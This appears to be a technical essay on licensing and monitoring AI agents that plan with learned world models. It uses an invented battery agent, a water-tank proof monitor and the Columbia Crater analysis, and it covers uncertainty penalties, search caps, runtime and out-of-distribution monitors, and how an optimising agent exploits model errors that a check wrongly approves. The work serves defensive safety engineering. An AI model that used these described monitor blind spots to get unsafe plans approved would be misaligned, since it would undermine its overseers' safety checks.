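Resubmissions count because an agent that changes a refused schedule and tries again is searching, even if it can't see inside the model. The ban on memory prevents the agent from spreading one long search over many days. Withholding the predicted temperatures makes the search harder, since the agent can't tell whether a small change has brought the schedule closer to approval.

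A stronger agent creates a new context of use, even if nothing else in the statement changes. It may need only 100 candidates to find an error that would have taken the old agent 10,000, so a limit on the number of candidates doesn't hold search effort constant between versions. A new objective also creates a new context. An agent rewarded for revenue looks for schedules that run hard when prices are high, while one rewarded for steadying the voltage may favour switching rapidly between charging and discharging. The engineers can keep their measurements of how the cells heat up, but they need new evidence about the schedules that the new agent chooses.

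### Penalties for uncertainty and halting states

Two papers from 2020 shaped much of the later work on model exploitation. Both concern *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from recorded data and can't collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

penalised reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*)

where *r* is the ordinary reward for action *a* in state *s*, *u* is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that a policy's total penalised reward in the model is a lower bound on its true return, provided that *u* is at least as large as the real error for every state and action. The proof adds up how much each error along the policy's path could inflate the predicted return, and subtracts at least that much.

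In practice, nobody knows an upper limit on the error. Yu and colleagues train several neural networks, each of which predicts a range of outcomes, and set *u* to the widest spread that any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". MOPO scored higher than the unpenalised method it builds on for 11 of 12 simulated robot datasets. On the other dataset, MOPO scored 23.7 and the unpenalised method scored 56.0.

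A designer shouldn't copy the formula into a licence, because a large enough profit can outweigh the penalty. The designer should instead add the allowance for uncertainty to the prediction that the system checks against the safety limit. If the invented model predicts a peak of 43.8 °C and the designer requires a margin of three times an estimated error of 0.5 °C, the system should compare 45.3 °C with the limit and refuse the plan.

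Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard boundary instead. They call a combination of state and action *known* if someone can guarantee that the model's transition probabilities are within a distance α of the truth. Everything else is *unknown*, even where the model happens to be right. They then alter the model so that any unknown combination leads to an extra state, HALT, which the agent can never leave and which costs it a penalty κ at every step. The altered model can overestimate a policy's value by at most

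2γ*R*α / (1 − γ)²

if the starting conditions are known exactly. *R* is the largest possible reward or loss per step, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The bound is loose. With *R* = 1, an effective horizon of 48 steps and an α of 1 per cent, the overestimate could reach about 45, when no policy can be worth more than 48.

The working version trains four networks and treats a combination as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. On several simulated robots, planning without HALT improved performance at first, but performance could deteriorate after a few hundred rounds of training. Progress was much steadier with HALT. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea, stopping predicted trajectories where such networks disagree. Without that step, its method performed worse than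 the policy it was meant to improve on.

Yu and colleagues see an advantage in a soft penalty because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar conditions. That may be worth it for a robot in a simulator, but it is a reason to prefer the halting state for a licence, since one of those actions may start a fire. The battery's system should refuse any schedule predicted to pass through an unknown combination of temperature, charge and power.

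### Testing the agent's own plans and capping its search

The most direct remedy is to test the schedules the agent chooses. Wang and colleagues point out that a model whose probabilities are right on average may still be wrong about the plans a planner selects. They suggest checking whether the optimiser tends to select plans on which the model is uncertain. For the battery, engineers could let the agent search as usual, run its chosen schedules on the enclosed modules with an independent cut-off, and compare the model's errors on those schedules with its errors on ordinary ones.

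Tian and colleagues run the planner's current plan after every round and count the problems that the planner solves in one round but fails in a later one. They suggest starting with about 50 problems, which is enough to reveal a planner that loses half its solutions, but not a rare danger. Fifty dispatches without harm would show only that the harm rate is below about 1 in 17, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 harmless trials. However, trials of schedules that the agent chose already include the effect of its search, as long as the agent, its search effort and its objective stay the same.

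Developers can also train the model on its failures. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly corrects the trajectories that a planner produces and adds them to the model's training data. This makes the model reliable in more states. But the result is a new model, and the planner may find errors in it that the old tests didn't cover.

If the engineers have tested only randomly drawn schedules, they can cap the search instead. When each candidate has a chance *q* of being wrongly approved and the agent sees *N* candidates, the chance that it meets a wrongly approved one is at most *Nq*. Whatever its objective, the chosen schedule is therefore within the tolerance if

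*Nq* ≤ ε

With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and a *q* of 1 in 10,000, the agent may consider only one candidate. For the 100 candidates in the table, *q* must be at most 1 in a million, which would take about 3 million harmless trials to support. The rule also assumes that the agent draws its candidates from the same source as the engineers did, and doesn't use the results of earlier draws to guide later ones.

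This makes the cap hard to justify by counting alone, though it can still help. In the Wall task, stopping at a round chosen on separate problems raised the success rate from 39 to 56 per cent, but in another navigation task it made no difference. A designer can also keep the candidates close to familiar behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) does this by sampling around a robot's usual action, and reports that it reduces exploitation without eliminating it.

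### When the model is confidently wrong

Penalties and halting states work only if the estimate of uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the predicted return and the predicted uncertainty may both be inaccurate outside the training data. Networks trained on the same records can also learn the same mistake, so that their predictions agree but are wrong.

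Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the Wall task to such a mistake. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on the validation data looked normal. The planner found plans with oversized actions that relied on this discrepancy. Penalising disagreement among five versions of the predictor raised the success rate from 39 to 61 per cent. Retraining on corrected positions instead raised it to 82 per cent.

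The model's predictions were little help in identifying plans that would fail. On problems that the planner had already solved, the researchers tried to tell failing plans from sound ones by their predicted cost, the unfamiliarity of the predicted end state, and several other measures of novelty. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no score based on the prediction did better than 0.56 in the Wall task. The search had selected plans whose predicted end states looked normal. Limiting actions to the range of the training data didn't solve the problem either, because some failing plans combined ordinary actions in a sequence that the model mispredicted.

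Their own remedy, a *round-trip check*, worked better. A small network estimates from the predicted states which actions produced them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success in the Wall task to 76 per cent, but in 10 per cent of the problems where the planner found a working plan during its search, its final plan still failed. Where planners had rarely lost a working plan, the check brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. A similar check on the battery could detect a schedule whose power settings don't fit the predicted charge, but it could miss one where the predicted charge is right and the predicted temperature is wrong.

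Suppose the battery's temperature sensors have always read 2 °C too low. Every network trained on their records will share the error, and so will any test that relies on the same sensors. The networks will all predict a peak of 44 °C for a schedule that heats the cells to 46 °C, and an agent that searches for profit will often choose schedules close to the limit. Training more networks won't reveal the fault. The engineers need to measure the cells with separately calibrated thermometers while the battery runs the schedules the agent has chosen.

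## Keeping actions inside the context and detecting exits

Good measurements show the engineers where the battery's model is accurate, but they don't stop the agent from proposing a schedule for a 38 °C afternoon, or a cooling unit from failing halfway through an approved schedule. Both are *exits*, which are actions, or states they lead to, that fall outside the stated context of use. A designer can deal with exits by restricting the actions available to the agent, having the system reject any plan with a step outside the context, or adding a *runtime monitor*, which checks during operation that the assumptions behind a model or proof still hold.

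### Choosing between the three means

The choice depends mostly on when somebody can know the relevant fact. Engineers know at design time that the battery's statement excludes email, so they can leave the agent without an email account. They can't know in advance how warm the cells will be at six this evening, so the system has to check the temperature when the agent submits its plan. Nobody knows whether the cooling units will keep running for the next four hours, so something has to monitor them during that time.

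Restricting actions is the most reliable of the three because it requires no prediction. It is also the least selective, since an agent without email can't send harmless messages either. It also can't handle an action that is safe at some times and dangerous at others, such as running at full power for an hour.

The system should handle those cases by rejecting the whole plan, not just deleting the offending step. If a schedule charges the battery for two hours and then discharges it at 45 MW, deleting the discharge would leave the battery full when it would have been empty under the plan. The agent has to submit a new schedule, which counts towards its limit of 100 candidates.

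Monitoring can detect problems after an action has been approved, but often detects them late. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that a system can discard a bad command before it takes effect, but can detect a physical deviation in its measurements only after the deviation has begun. Monitoring alone is therefore poor protection against irreversible actions, such as placing a market order.

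All three means depend on the written statement, because the world model usually doesn't contain the limits. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) notes that operational assumptions and safety constraints are often outside such models, and that a deployed system must keep checking whether those assumptions hold.

### How ModelPlex carries a proof over to a real system

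A monitor that checks only the safety limit itself warns too late. If a water tank's alarm sounds when the level passes the maximum, the tank has already overflowed. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to derive an earlier warning from a safety proof.

Their example is a tank with a maximum level *m*. A controller measures the level *x* at least every ε seconds and then sets the flow *f*, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. The method has four steps:

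1. Engineers write a model of the controller and the physics. The controller may choose any flow between −1 and (*m* − *x*)/ε, and the level then changes at the rate *f*. The upper limit is the inflow that would exactly fill the remaining space before the controller runs again.
2. They prove that every run of the model that starts between 0 and *m* stays there.
3. A theorem prover works out what must be true of two successive observations for the model to explain the change between them. It settles part of this question in advance. The part that depends on actual measurements becomes the runtime condition.
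4. During operation, the monitor puts the measurements into the condition. If the condition fails, the system switches to its fallback, such as draining the tank.

For the tank, the condition is

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε, *x*⁺ = *x* + *f t*, 0 ≤ *t* ≤ ε, *x* ≥ 0 and *x*⁺ ≥ 0

where *x* is the earlier level, *x*⁺ the later one and *t* the time between them. If the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of successive observations meets the condition, the current level is safe too. Each such pair is a step that the model could have taken, so the whole history is a possible run of the model, and the proof covers every possible run. The new state "inherits the safety proof", in the words of *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study that applies the same method to self-driving cars.

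If the tank has a capacity of 100 litres and contains 95, and the controller runs every 10 seconds, the largest permitted inflow is (100 − 95)/10, or 0.5 litres per second.

| Inflow chosen (litres per second) | Level 10 seconds later (litres) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.0 | The condition holds, because 95 + 0.4 × 10 = 99 |
| 0.7 | Not reached | The condition fails before the valve opens |
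| 0.4 | 99.6 | The condition fails, because the model can't explain 0.6 litres |

In the last row the tank is still below its maximum, so an alarm based only on the level would not go off. But if a faulty valve is letting in an extra 0.06 litres per second, the level could exceed the maximum in the next step. At 99.6 litres the controller may still choose an inflow of 0.04 litres per second, and with the leak the level would reach 100.6 litres.

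Mitsch and Platzer simulated a similar case with a tank. A check on the controller's commands stopped an unsafe command at 4 seconds. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unexpected inflow disturbed the tank. The check on commands could not detect this disturbance, but the check on successive tank levels detected it at 14 seconds. The fallback kept the tank safe because the disturbance was small.

Before each command takes effect, a *prediction monitor* tests whether any deviation up to a stated size could push the level over the limit. If engineers allow for 0.06 litres per second of unexplained inflow, a command of 0.4 passes when the level is 95 litres, because the level can't exceed 99.6. A command of 0.45 fails, because the level could reach 100.1. Somebody has to justify the 0.06, however, because no guarantee is possible without some limit on how far reality can stray from the model.

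Real sensor readings also never fit an exact equation, so a monitor built on the ideal model would trigger the fallback constantly. The solution is to include the expected errors in the model before proving it safe. If the level reading may be off by 1 litre and the flow may be 10 per cent higher than commanded, the largest permitted inflow at a reading of 95 drops from 0.5 to (100 − 95 − 1)/(1.1 × 10), or about 0.36. Allowing for larger errors reduces false alarms but restricts the controller more.

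The method is useful for AI agents because the monitor needs no access to the program that makes the choices. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies it to a neural network that drives a car. In a simple example, the chosen velocity *v*⁺ must satisfy *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0, where *p* is the car's position and *T* is the time until the next decision. The checks also take little computation. In the 2016 experiments, the conditions on the controllers for cruise control, a ground robot and a speed limit contained between 78 and 163 operations.

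The difficulty is that someone must first write equations that fit the system and prove something about them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that proving a bouncing-ball model safe does not make a car safer, even if the model's file is renamed "car". A condition derived from that proof and checked at runtime would at least reveal the mistake, because a car would violate it almost immediately.

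Engineers can write such equations for heat in a battery, but a learned world model usually has none that a prover could use. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor for systems whose safety argument is itself a neural network. The monitor reduces the work by verifying only the regions that the system is about to enter, instead of every possible state. It detected violations in a satellite rendezvous task, but that task is very different from predicting what a factory manager will do.

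### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

When there is no proof to monitor, the system can look for signs that a learned model is operating in unfamiliar conditions, which researchers call *out-of-distribution detection*. One method is to compare the model's predictions with what happens. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a robot's world model continuously predicts the next few states, and the system later averages the differences between the predicted and observed states. This error stays fairly flat in familiar conditions, so the system can detect a change by checking the error against a fixed threshold. If the battery's model predicts 31 °C after half an hour and the sensors read 34 °C, something has probably changed, but the error alone isn't enough to tell whether it is the weather, the cooling or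 a sensor.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, recommends monitoring sensor data, the surrounding context, the flow of data, the model's behaviour (such as its response time) and its outputs. Detectors also need to recognise gradual shifts across many inputs as well as single odd ones. For example, if every day of a summer is a little warmer than the same day last year, each reading may look normal on its own.

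In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments. They trained ten agents in each environment and introduced faults such as noisy sensors and stuck actuators. Their own detector performed best, scoring a faulty step above a normal one in about 96 per cent of comparisons. It scores each transition both forwards and backwards in time, but they recommend a simpler version that uses only the forward direction and performed about as well.

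The result looks less impressive at a fixed threshold. When the threshold was low enough to catch 95 per cent of the faulty steps, the detector also flagged 12.8 per cent of the normal ones. At that rate, the invented battery, with its 288 steps a day, would have about 37 false alarms a day, or about one and a half an hour, which most operators would soon learn to ignore. If one step in 1,000 were a real exit, only about 1 alarm in 136 would be genuine. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's performance at the frequency of real events in operation, along with its false alarms per operating hour.

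Older results may overstate how well detectors work. A detector's score can rise during a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing the periods before and after a fault partly measures this drift. Mittag and colleagues found that eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect faults in runs that had none. They therefore compared each faulty step with the same moment in a matching run without the fault. Designers should check which comparison a high detection rate comes from.

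The main comparison also leaves out gradual drift, such as battery wear, because the researchers could set up a usable test of it in only three of the six environments.

Delay in detection matters too. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which monitors robots for signs that they will not finish a task, sets two objectives for a monitor, which are to raise few false alarms and to detect early the runs that fail. These objectives conflict. The detector by Mittag and colleagues averages its score over the last 20 steps, which makes it more accurate but slower to respond. In the invented battery, 20 steps take 100 minutes, almost half of a dispatch. To use such an average, the owner would need to sample the sensors far more often than every five minutes.

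### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* replaces a guessed threshold with one that has a known error rate. Suppose the engineers have 99 past dispatches, all inside the context. They score each one by how uncertain the model was about it, sort the scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. If the next dispatch comes from the same source as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the distribution of the scores.

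In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use this to set the threshold for a robot's world model. They calibrate on whole runs because the steps within a run depend on each other. The same precaution makes sense for the battery. If the steps were independent, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per step would interrupt 38 per cent of its 48-step dispatches.

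The guarantee limits how often familiar runs trigger the alarm, but not how many exits go undetected. To limit missed exits in the same way, the engineers would need a representative sample of future exits, which nobody has for an open-ended agent. Even the limit on false alarms depends on new dispatches resembling the old ones, and an agent that searches for unusual schedules can easily produce ones that don't.

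We therefore have to measure how many exits a threshold catches. Seo and colleagues did this by raising and lowering the threshold for a simulated car. The car's world model had learned from 1,000 safe runs, with no examples of the car entering the danger zone.

| Threshold | Safe states recognised as safe | Unsafe states recognised as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 85% | 96% |
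| Calibrated value | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 98% | 43% |

Raising the threshold gave the car five percentage points more freedom but removed more than half of the protection. The calibrated value worked well for this car and this danger zone, but it may not for others.

The same trade-off appeared in a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Without any filter, 41 per cent of attempts ended in failure and 1 per cent ran out of time. With the method Seo and colleagues prefer, 20 per cent failed and 8 per cent ran out of time. A variant that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty cut failures slightly further, to 18 per cent, but 28 per cent of attempts ran out of time. The preferred method halved the failures, which is useful, but a 20 per cent failure rate is still far above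 a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) notes that most methods for filtering a robot's actions through a learned model have no formal guarantees. It uses conformal prediction inside the planner to give the planned motion a calibrated probability of staying safe. The method still requires calibration data that resemble what the robot will encounter.

### Variables that nobody measures

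A monitor can only compare the numbers it receives. Suppose the water tank's level sensor always reads 3 litres too low. The tank holds 98 litres, the reading is 95, and the controller chooses the permitted inflow of 0.5 litres per second. Ten seconds later the reading is 100, as the condition requires, but the actual amount is 103 litres and the tank has overflowed. The monitor misses the error because the condition compares two readings that are both 3 litres too low, so the error cancels out. Allowing for a 3-litre sensor error in the model would have prevented the overflow, but someone would have had to know that the sensor could be that far off.

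Often there is no sensor. Mitsch and Platzer observe in their 2018 paper that the variables that determine a model's accuracy may be ones nobody can measure. A monitor then has to infer them from how other variables change over time. For example, the battery has no sensor for dust in the cooling filters. If the cells cool more slowly than usual after every dispatch, the filters may be clogged, or the cells may be worn and giving off more heat. The temperature readings alone may not distinguish the two.

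The designer can respond by adding a sensor (here, one for airflow), by assuming the worst about the unmeasured variable, or by making inspection a condition of use. The battery's statement leaves out smoke and dust, so an airflow sensor would probably be worthwhile at a site where wildfires are common.

### When the model predicts whether it will leave its own context

The checks on starting temperature and weather use sensors and forecasts. But a schedule that starts inside the context can take the battery outside it two hours later, and to reject that schedule in advance, the system has to predict the battery's state at that point. The natural source of that prediction is the world model, but this is circular because the system relies on the model only inside the context and would be using it to predict whether the battery will stay there.

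The mistake that matters occurs when the real state leaves the context but the model predicts that it stays inside. Validation tests provide little evidence of how often this happens, because they were run inside the context. The model may be accurate to within 1 °C on every permitted dispatch and still predict an ordinary temperature for a schedule that takes the cells into conditions outside the context.

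Learned world models tend to predict familiar outcomes in unfamiliar situations, so inspecting the predicted state is a weak test of whether the agent has left the context. In an illustration by Seo and colleagues, a world model had no experience of a car entering one of two danger zones. When the model was used to predict a drive into that zone, its prediction had the car jump to a safe position outside. In their car simulation, a detector that used only predicted states recognised 56 per cent of the unsafe states. Adding the action raised this to 87 per cent, and their preferred measure, the disagreement among several predictors about each transition, reached 95 per cent.

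Those improvements reduce the circularity but don't remove it, because the predictors learned from the same data as the world model. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition counts as familiar. They also assume that the robot starts in familiar conditions and that no unknown disturbance occurs. A designer can't assume this about a power grid for long.

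A better reply is to use checks that don't ask the model anything. Suppose the engineers establish on the enclosed modules that the battery never heats up by more than 8 °C for each hour at full power, even on the hottest permitted day. With 2 °C for sensor error, a simple rule follows:

starting temperature + 2 °C + 8 °C × hours at full power ≤ 45 °C

A dispatch with 90 minutes at full power passes from a start of 24 °C, because the total is 38. From 35 °C it fails, because the total is 49, even if the world model predicts a harmless peak of 43. If both the rule and the model have to approve, an optimistic error in the model can't by itself overheat the cells. (The rule as written covers only full power and rest, so the engineers would need a similar figure for intermediate levels.)

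The rule is itself a model, but it has a single heating rate that engineers can test under the worst permitted conditions, and its result doesn't depend on the order of the steps. An agent that tries thousands of schedules will find ones close to the limit, but if the heating rate really is a maximum, it can't find an unsafe sequence that the rule allows. The rule will reduce revenue because it will block many dispatches that would have been safe.

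*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) supports a similar division of labour. It argues that systems built on large general-purpose models should not have "unconstrained authority over safety-critical behaviour", because they depend on learned abstractions and uncertain perception. A monitor watches the observable state, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor finds continued operation is no longer justified.

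Independent checks only partly remove the need to rely on the world model's predictions about where its own context of use ends. They need a simple quantity that limits the harm, as time at full power limits heating. Where no such quantity exists, the system must either rely on those predictions or prevent the agent from taking the action.

### The three means applied to the battery

Most entries in the battery's statement need only one or two of the three means.

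| Entry in the statement | Means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 MW | Restriction: the battery's controller can't exceed it | The controller itself fails |
| Form of the schedule, with rest at the end | Rejection before the first step | Very little, since a program can read the whole schedule |
| Hottest reading at most 35 °C at the start | Rejection before the first step | A cell without a sensor is hotter |
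| Outdoor temperature from −5 to 35 °C | Rejection by forecast, then monitoring | The heat arrives too quickly for the fallback |
| Cooling units at standard settings | Restriction: the agent can't change them; monitoring for faults | Dust reduces the airflow |
| Feeder in its usual arrangement | Monitoring of a signal from the grid operator | The signal arrives late |
| No email | Restriction: no account | Another program sends email for the agent |

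The power limit is the easiest entry to check, because the command itself contains the number, and whether it is within the limit doesn't depend on the weather, the market or anybody's reaction. The designer should enforce the limit in the battery's controller rather than in the agent's software, so that it applies to every program that sends a command.

A program can also check properties of an email, such as its recipient, length and sending time, but these don't determine the email's effect. Whether the agent writes "will supply 40 MW" or "could supply 40 MW" may decide whether the grid operator lets another generator shut down. To reject the dangerous version, the system would need to predict how this operator will read it that evening, so the same circularity returns, and no simple rule avoids it. Monitoring doesn't help much either, because no sensor records what the operator now believes,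 and the first measurable sign may be the generator shutting down.

If the owner badly wants the agent to communicate, the designer can restrict what it can send until sending a message resembles issuing a power command. The agent might choose between two fixed messages, "available" and "not available", after the grid operator has agreed how it will respond to each. Engineers could then examine two known responses instead of every way the operator might interpret free text. This channel would still need its own statement and evidence, and a person would write all other emails.

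## What a credibility claim is worth after an exit

These checks will miss some exits, and the monitor will detect others only after the battery has left its context. The world model keeps producing predictions either way, and somebody has to decide how much to trust them. NASA's engineers faced this decision in January 2003, after a block of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing.

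### A model used on foam 400 times too large

Analysts at the contractor Boeing estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which uses a single equation to predict how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. They normally used it on launch day to judge whether small pieces of ice were a threat. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the tests behind Crater used projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches, each aimed at a single tile. Nobody tested larger projectiles because nobody believed larger debris could hit the shuttle.

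The board's best estimate of the foam block was 20 by 10 by 6 inches, or 1,200 cubic inches, which is 400 times the largest tested volume. The larger of the analysts' two estimates during the flight comes to 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the largest tested volume.

A check of the equation's separate inputs looks much less alarming:

| Input | Permitted range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
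| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density of the foam (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

Only the diameter is out of range, by a factor of three. These ranges would also allow a cylinder 2 inches wide and 40 inches long, with a volume of about 126 cubic inches, although the tests stopped at 3 cubic inches. For pieces of the same shape, material and speed, Crater's predicted depth is proportional to the diameter, so going from 2 inches to 6 triples the prediction. The tests provide no evidence that this proportion holds at 6 inches, or when a block hits several tiles at once.

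Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles are thick, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to extreme heat during re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in the tests with small projectiles, and because the equation ignores the dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not gone through the tiles.

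In their first reason, the engineers assume that an error measured inside the context has the same direction outside it. Crater might overestimate the damage from a 3-cubic-inch piece and underestimate the damage from a block 400 times larger. The board wrote that outside the validated limits "Crater's precision is unknown". The second reason is better because the strong layer is there whatever hits it, but the engineers had no test of how large a block that layer could stop.

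Crater's alarming prediction concerned the shuttle's tiles, but the foam did its critical damage to the front edge of the wing, according to the board's findings, which Spaceflight Now reprinted. That edge is made of reinforced carbon panels, which Crater's tile equation doesn't cover, so the prediction wasn't a correct warning that people ignored.

For the carbon panels, the analysts had a similar equation, calibrated with ice in 1984. It predicted that debris would penetrate at impact angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit the front edge, the angle was 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate at that angle, and they made no further calculation.

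Investigators later fired a block of foam at a real panel and made a hole in it. Warwick reported on the aviation site FlightGlobal that the damage surprised the testers. In an earlier test, a corner of the block had hit the panel and only cracked it, but this time the flat side hit. If turning the block could make that much difference, a rough argument from ice to foam could hardly establish how much damage the foam would do.

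### Why the result supports neither alarm nor reassurance

A result is evidence of damage only if the model produces it more often when there is damage than when there isn't. In the form of odds,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | damage) / P(result | no damage)

Tests give some idea of the last two probabilities inside the context of use, but nobody knows them outside it. Crater may predict penetration for every block of 1,200 cubic inches, harmless or not. Both probabilities would then be 1, and its prediction would give no reason to revise the odds of damage. The same goes for a reassuring result. If the battery's world model returns 43 °C for any dispatch on a 38 °C afternoon, that prediction is no reason to think the cells will stay below 45 °C.

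The engineers should therefore have stayed as worried as they were before they ran Crater, when they already wanted to see the wing. They asked for pictures, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team, wrote in an email that without better images the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Managers turned the requests down. The board also found that the team's assumptions and uncertainty never fully reached the managers.

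These failures of communication shaped NASA's response. The administrator appointed a group, known as the Diaz Team, to find lessons for the whole agency, and in January 2004 the team called for a standard for models and simulations. According to *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, work on the first edition began in May 2005, an interim version followed in late 2006, and the permanent one appeared in July 2008. Their review of existing guidance had found no such standard at any US federal agency.

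The standard had to suit many kinds of model, so its drafters mostly specified what engineers must report to decision makers and left the methods to specialists. The overall goal was to properly convey a result's credibility to the people making critical decisions. This addresses what went wrong with Crater, but it depends on somebody reading the report, and no one reads anything between the battery's prediction and its discharge. Another of the Diaz Team's objectives, to find practices that stop users from entering out-of-bounds values, transfers better to an agent.

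### Three views of an exit

Engineers can reasonably disagree about how much of a credibility claim remains after an exit. The strictest view is that the claim lapses, because it covered only the stated context of use. This view requires the least evidence about the model, since the designer has to show only that the system detects exits and that its fallback works without the model. The drawback is that the system discards predictions that are probably fine, because the laws of heat don't change when the weather warms from 34.9 to 35.1 °C.

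On a more lenient view, the claim weakens gradually as the system moves further outside the context of use. NASA's placards are closer to this view, since they must state how far a user exceeded a limit. For the invented battery, suppose the model's error is at most 1 °C when it is 35 °C outside, and grows by at most 0.4 °C for each further degree. At 38 °C the engineers would allow for an error of 2.2 °C. They could accept a predicted peak of 42 °C, since 44.2 °C is below 45 °C, but would refuse one of 43 °C.

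The calculation is reliable only if the figure of 0.4 is. The engineers could get that figure from tests on hotter days, but once they have enough of those tests they can widen the context instead. They can't get it from the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which may be low exactly where the model is wrong. The calculation would also fail if the error jumped suddenly. For example, if the cooling units switch themselves off at 37 °C to protect their compressors, the error jumps at that point, and a smooth allowance based on milder weather would not cover it.

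Errors also build up along a chain of predictions. Blattnig and colleagues recount that, after the accident, NASA engineers linked several classes of model to study debris, and a review group criticised them for paying too little attention to how the uncertainty in one model feeds into the next. A world model that predicts step by step has the same problem, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a dispatch leaves the context at step 10, each of the remaining 38 predictions starts from a state that may already be wrong.

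The third view is that some parts of the model survive an exit and others don't. Conservation of energy holds at 38 °C as well as at 20. Suppose 5 per cent of the energy that the battery delivers turns into heat in the cells. An hour at 40 MW then releases 2 megawatt-hours, or 7,200 megajoules, of heat. If the cells weigh 600 tonnes and each tonne takes 1 megajoule to warm by 1 °C, their average temperature can rise by at most

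7,200 / 600 = 12 °C

even if every cooling unit has stopped, provided that the surroundings aren't warmer than the cells. Someone can use this figure in conditions where nobody has tested the world model.

But each number in the calculation needs its own support outside the context of use. Worn cells turn more than 5 per cent of the energy into heat. The hottest cell may warm up much faster than the average. A damaged cell can also release chemical energy that the calculation leaves out, which makes the result wrong even though the law still holds.

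The Columbia investigation provides a real example of partial survival. Walker (2003), in *Impact Modeling*, found a simple theory of damage for the tiles but none for the carbon panels. The physics of the load still carried over to the panels. The load depends on the speed at right angles to the surface and on the area of contact. At a given speed, an impact at 21 degrees has a right-angle speed about 38 per cent higher than one at 15 degrees. The analysts could rely on this physics, but finding out whether a panel would break required firing foam at one.

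This view is harder to apply to a learned world model. Engineers can separate the energy balance in a hand-written model from its less reliable parts, but in a neural network the same weights produce every output. The part that stays credible after an exit therefore has to run as a separate check, with its own evidence.

For licensing, the credibility claim should lapse by default after an exit. A designer who wants to keep relying on the model can state a separate claim, with a bound on how fast the error grows or a law that still applies, and then test it. People deciding how urgently to respond to an exit may use the lenient view more freely, because they aren't permitting the agent to do anything.

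### Adding up the battery's total risk

A certified harm rate applies only to dispatches that stay inside the context, so the owner needs a figure for all dispatches. Let *c* be the certified rate, *e* the share of dispatches with an exit, *m* the share of exits that the system misses, and *f* the chance of harm when the system detects an exit and uses its fallback. If every missed exit causes harm, then

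total risk ≤ (1 − *e*)*c* + *em* + *e*(1 − *m*)*f*

Suppose the invented battery has a certified rate of 1 in 10,000, 1 per cent of its dispatches have an exit, the system misses 10 per cent of those exits, and the fallback causes harm 1 time in 1,000.

| Kind of dispatch | Share of dispatches | Chance of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000099 |
| Exit, missed | 0.1% | Certain, by assumption | 0.001000 |
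| Exit, detected | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000009 |
| All | 100% | | 0.001108 |

The bound is about 1.1 in 1,000, or eleven times the certified figure. At 2,190 dispatches a year, that allows more than two harmful events a year, whereas the certified rate alone would mean about one every four and a half years.

Missed exits make up about 90 per cent of the bound. If the engineers perfected the model inside its context, the bound would still be ten times the certified rate. Perfecting the fallback would barely change it, but halving the number of missed exits would cut it by 45 per cent. An owner with money for one improvement should probably spend it on detecting or preventing exits.

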